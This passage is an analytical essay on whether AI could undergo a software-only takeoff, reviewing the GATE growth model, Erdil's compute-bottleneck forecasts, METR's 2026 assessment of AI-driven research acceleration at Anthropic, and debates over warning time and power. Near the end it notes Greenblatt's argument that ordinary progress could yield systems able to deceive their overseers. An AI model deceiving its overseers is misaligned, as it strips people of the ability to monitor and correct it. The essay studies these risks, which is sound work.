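The model's investment figures are even harder to believe. It has the world spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho took the gap between this and actual spending as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they acknowledged that investors might be considering something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the model's planner knows by default that full automation is coming, and its AI can do physical work without robots.

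In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They found little justification for the curve GATE uses to convert compute into automation. They also objected to using a single elasticity for every pair of tasks, since nobody knows how well one task, such as trimming hedges, can substitute for another, such as driving buses. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's forecasts, and recommends the model more for general patterns than for exact numbers.

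### Whether GATE counts against a software-only takeoff

In GATE, software, chips and the economy all grow together, much as the sceptics expect. Whether this is evidence for their view depends on the equation for software efficiency:

(1/S) · dS/dt = θ · S^(−φ) · R^λ

The equation has the same form as the one in the simple model of the feedback loop, but R is spending on software research. *GATE* explains that this avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately. In the model, better AI therefore helps software research only by making the world richer. Even if AI made researchers a thousand times cheaper, a dollar of research would achieve no more than before.

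With the default values in the paper's explanation (λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.32), a tenfold improvement in software cuts its growth rate by slightly more than half if spending stays the same. Keeping the original growth rate would take about 190 times as much money. The low value of λ comes from multiplying the Stockfish estimate of about 0.4 by 0.35, because extra money buys proportionally less extra research labour. That adjustment makes sense for scarce human experts, but much less sense for AI researchers that a company can copy.

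The model also limits how efficient software can become. The paper gives the default limit as 10,000 times today's efficiency in one place and 100,000 times in another, and progress slows well before reaching it. Davidson and Ho define a takeoff as roughly a 100,000-fold gain within a year, so the default settings rule one out under either limit.

Potlogea and Ho wrote in a note that a software-only takeoff, as people usually imagine it, is not possible in GATE. In the model, software could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. GATE assumes the disputed point, so it isn't evidence against a software-only takeoff.

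The model also cannot show that ordinary work matters more than research, because it leaves out AI's effect on research in the rest of the economy. It does show that automating ordinary work could be enough to cause explosive growth, given its assumptions about compute and tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch, saw the missing feedback as a serious flaw. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he praised how GATE turns income from automation into new chip factories. But he thought it made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI's superhuman speed and quality. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median forecast. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections, and was unsure whether different settings could fix the problem. The equation suggests they could not, because no setting lets the same money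 buy more research when AI researchers become cheaper.

The economist Ben Golub was far more positive in a review also published by Epoch AI. He called the model "an impressive achievement" and recommended publication. He particularly liked how it treats software, which improves every existing chip, while better hardware helps only new ones. His main concern was that the model keeps ρ fixed. AI that helps experienced staff today might supervise or replace them later, and he thought this could alter many of the predictions. He also wanted a clearer explanation of how larger models could make complex tasks cheaper to run, and questioned whether society invests too little in AI, given risks that the companies do not pay for.

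The authors advise caution about predictions of growth after full automation. They held total factor productivity constant partly because letting AI raise it would, under many settings, make growth accelerate without limit, which their method cannot easily handle. Models like theirs often show growth levelling off once AI does every task, but the authors do not know whether that would still happen if AI also sped up research in fields other than AI.

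## What the sceptics forecast and what follows for AI safety

If AI cannot improve itself explosively on a fixed supply of chips, its progress depends on growing investment, and spending on AI is a rough guide to how fast it advances. Erdil used spending this way in April 2025, asking when the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, would match the value of all the work people can do remotely.

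Jobs that people can do from home earn US workers about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives a world total of roughly $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have a smaller share of remote jobs than the US. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing at its past rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven or eight years.

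Erdil doubted that NVIDIA's revenue would keep growing at its earlier rate. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. NVIDIA's growth had already become linear, adding about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter since early 2023. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He chose a path between exponential and linear growth, in which the growth rate falls by around 30% each time revenue doubles.

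He thought the exact percentage affected the date but not the conclusion, since any slowdown at all would put full automation of remote work decades away. A simple calculation suggests otherwise. Start from $100 billion, roughly what the world spent on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, and let the first doubling take a year:

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
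| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 34 |
| 50% (straight-line growth) | About 200 |

A mild slowdown adds only about three years. On these assumptions, a slowdown of just over 20% would produce Erdil's median of about 20 years, and his own figure of 30% would produce a longer timeline.

His second calculation leads more directly to 20 years. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces, and estimated 10^15 operations per second for each brain. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips together matched about four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains by 2045. The calculation assumes that AI will at first be no more efficient than a brain. As evidence, Erdil noted that income from AI was only about $10,000 a year per top-end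 chip, close to world output per person.

### Forty years, thirty years, twenty years

In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil estimated how long it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40, twice as long as his later median.

Most of the gap between Cotra and Erdil came from Erdil's doubts about models based on growth in compute, such as one Davidson had built. Erdil gave a 50% chance that these models would capture most of what mattered, in which case he expected to agree with Cotra. If they did not, he saw no other clear route to human-level AI and defaulted to much longer timescales.

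Erdil and Cotra also disagreed about how flexible an AI must be to do AI research. Erdil thought AI might be unable to fully automate this research because it is weak at transferring skills to new tasks. Cotra replied that a company could train AI directly on machine-learning engineering, so the AI might speed up research without being flexible in general.

By the time of his recorded debate with Barnett, released in March 2025, Erdil had cut his median forecast for remote work to about 30 years. Barnett asked why someone whose forecasts kept getting shorter should not adopt a short one immediately. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to show a bias. A month later, he wrote that his median was about 20 years, which makes that answer less convincing.

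People who doubt a software-only takeoff need not expect long timelines. In their debate, Erdil and Barnett agreed that AI's main effects would come from ordinary work, and Barnett called the phrase "country of geniuses" in a data centre misleading. But Barnett thought it would take 10 to 15 years for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of consecutive years, while Erdil thought it would take about 35.

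They differed mainly in how hard they expected practical competence to be. Erdil relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for AI. Evolution has honed skills such as handling objects in nearly everyone, which leaves less room for AI to beat us easily. Chess ability, by contrast, varies enormously between people, and programs needed about 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency to get from club player to world champion. Erdil saw very fast progress in mathematics but much slower progress in agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it. Anthropic's Claude could explain how to leave a cave in a Pokémon game, but took about three days to get out.

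Besiroglu was slightly more optimistic than Erdil. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he suggested taking about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's forecast of 2045. He reasoned that AI had gained one major ability roughly every three years, while computing power grew about a thousandfold each time. He thought computing power could grow by only another three or four factors of ten before spending on it consumed a sizeable share of world output. He said he would change his mind if an AI could play through a newly released game it had never seen, as part of a broader ability to carry out long tasks.

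### The forecasts after 2025

Erdil considered his revenue forecast his most informative mistake. In 2023 he expected leading AI laboratories to take about a decade to reach revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By early 2025 he thought they would reach that level in 2028 or 2029.

Growth then sped up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. Still, the slowdown that Erdil's median relies on had not appeared in these companies' sales.

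A slowdown could still come from the supply of chips. Financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic. But leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's total stock of AI compute, partly because they have taken a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI noted that capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production from that level would take dramatic economic changes. This supports Erdil's expectation of a slowdown, though from a much higher level than the one he extrapolated from.

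The forecasters on the other side have also changed their forecasts. On the AI-risk podcast AXRP, in the episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's timeline later lengthened, then shortened again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later in 2026, he and his colleagues judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. So the scenario was somewhat too fast, but its errors were small compared with the difference between 4 years and 40.

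### Faster research at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

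The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central reasoning. But even people who take fast takeoffs seriously had expected less. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

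Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's estimate to how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The reasoning has four steps:

- A model's capability depends on training compute as well as software. To double the overall pace, software progress alone must speed up by more than two times, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 because the estimate is uncertain.
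- Software progress depends on research labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the increase in labour must be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. This brings the figure to about 10.
- Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times.

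If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles or triples the speed of software progress, compute is already holding research back a good deal. The figures also fit the sceptics' formula about as well as Cotra's. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the speed at an elasticity of 1, and 2.4 times at the sceptics' 0.7. METR's range is far too wide to distinguish between the two. A further tenfold gain would be more revealing, because speed would then reach 10 times the original at an elasticity of 1 but only about 3.7 times at 0.7.

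AI may also be learning to get more from each experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) tested AI systems on eight open-ended research problems. The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. The best human attempt used 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The study used 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem.

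This matters for the compute objection because choosing experiments 2.3 times more efficiently is like having 2.3 times the experimental compute. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores kept doubling about every 15 months throughout. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on one high-end chip. TasteVal therefore shows that AI can save compute on small experiments, but the strict version of the objection is about experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs.

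### Why fixed chips remain untested

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but laboratories also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

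If AI makes research labour ten times as productive, progress on the same chips speeds up about 3.5 times. If the company also buys ten times the experimental compute, progress speeds up tenfold, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Reducing METR's 80% by that proportion leaves AI with about 44% of the acceleration. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic's speed-up was about twofold and came while the industry was adding chips quickly, so it falls far short of Erdil's definition, which requires a tenfold speed-up on a nearly fixed stock of chips. The result supports the first step in the loop, that AI can speed up AI research, but nobody has observed what happens when the stock of chips stops growing.

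Cotra points out that AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the present pace of progress, because discoveries get harder and the human workforce grows only at its old rate. If acceleration did compound, superintelligence would arrive within a year by Cotra's naive extrapolation. With a fixed supply of chips, the same diminishing returns could instead slow progress back towards its earlier pace.

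### Warning time and who holds power

A takeoff that involves the whole economy would be hard to miss. Companies would replace staff with AI, economic growth would jump and voters would demand a response before AI had transformed the world. Governments and developers could adjust safeguards as problems appeared, while the systems were still weak enough to correct.

If AI improves mainly inside a few laboratories, the public might notice little until the systems there are far more capable than those on sale. Davidson and Eth therefore want safeguards in place before AI research is fully automated. They propose that companies measure how much AI is speeding up their software progress and set a limit on that acceleration that they will not exceed without adequate protections.

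Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind, and its experience in 2026 counts against relying on visible warnings. Its policy applies once AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, whether the company observes or expects this. Early in November the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

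The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. A twofold speed-up is far from a takeoff, but it went largely unseen outside the company for months, which weakens the case for waiting until the economy shows signs of trouble.

The two views also differ on who would end up with power. If progress depends on chips, a laboratory cannot get far ahead without buying more of them, and others still own much of the world's AI compute. A software-only takeoff would let one company widen its lead with the chips it already had, and governments would have less control. Tadepalli thinks the importance of experimental compute favours rules that restrict it. Those rules would work well if Erdil is right that compute is the bottleneck, but much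 less well if automated researchers can find ways to progress without more of it.

The sceptics themselves do not draw this conclusion in favour of restrictions. The Dwarkesh Podcast summarised Erdil and Besiroglu's position as saying that the whole "alignment" framing is wrong. In their debate, Erdil and Barnett preferred to think about many AI agents developing alongside society and its economic incentives, rather than one AI that either saves or destroys the world. The three founders of Mechanize later argued in *The future of AI is already written* that economic incentives make full automation inevitable and that people can mainly choose whether to hasten it. A compute bottleneck does not support this claim about incentives, because a few companies that need scarce chips are easier to slow down than software that anyone can improve.

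Greenblatt has argued that dangerous AI could arrive without a software-only takeoff. Ordinary growth in chips and software could produce systems able to deceive their overseers, and those systems would be just as dangerous if they took five years to build instead of one. A low probability of a software-only takeoff suggests there will be more time for safety work, but it is a weak reason to do less of that work, because the extra time helps only if developers and governments use it.

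### The dispute over Mechanize

Critics thought the founders of Mechanize were using that time to make the problem arrive sooner. When the company launched, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said this seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been contributing to work on more capable AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, respected the founders' earlier work but expected automating most labour to be a huge loss for most people.

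The founders answered that full automation could bring vast abundance and much higher living standards. Besiroglu added that people could prosper even if wages fell, because they also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare. For people who own little, this depends on governments sharing out the gains, which a company selling automation cannot promise. Neither argument addresses Habryka's objection to researchers studying AI progress for the public benefit and then using what they knew to speed it up.
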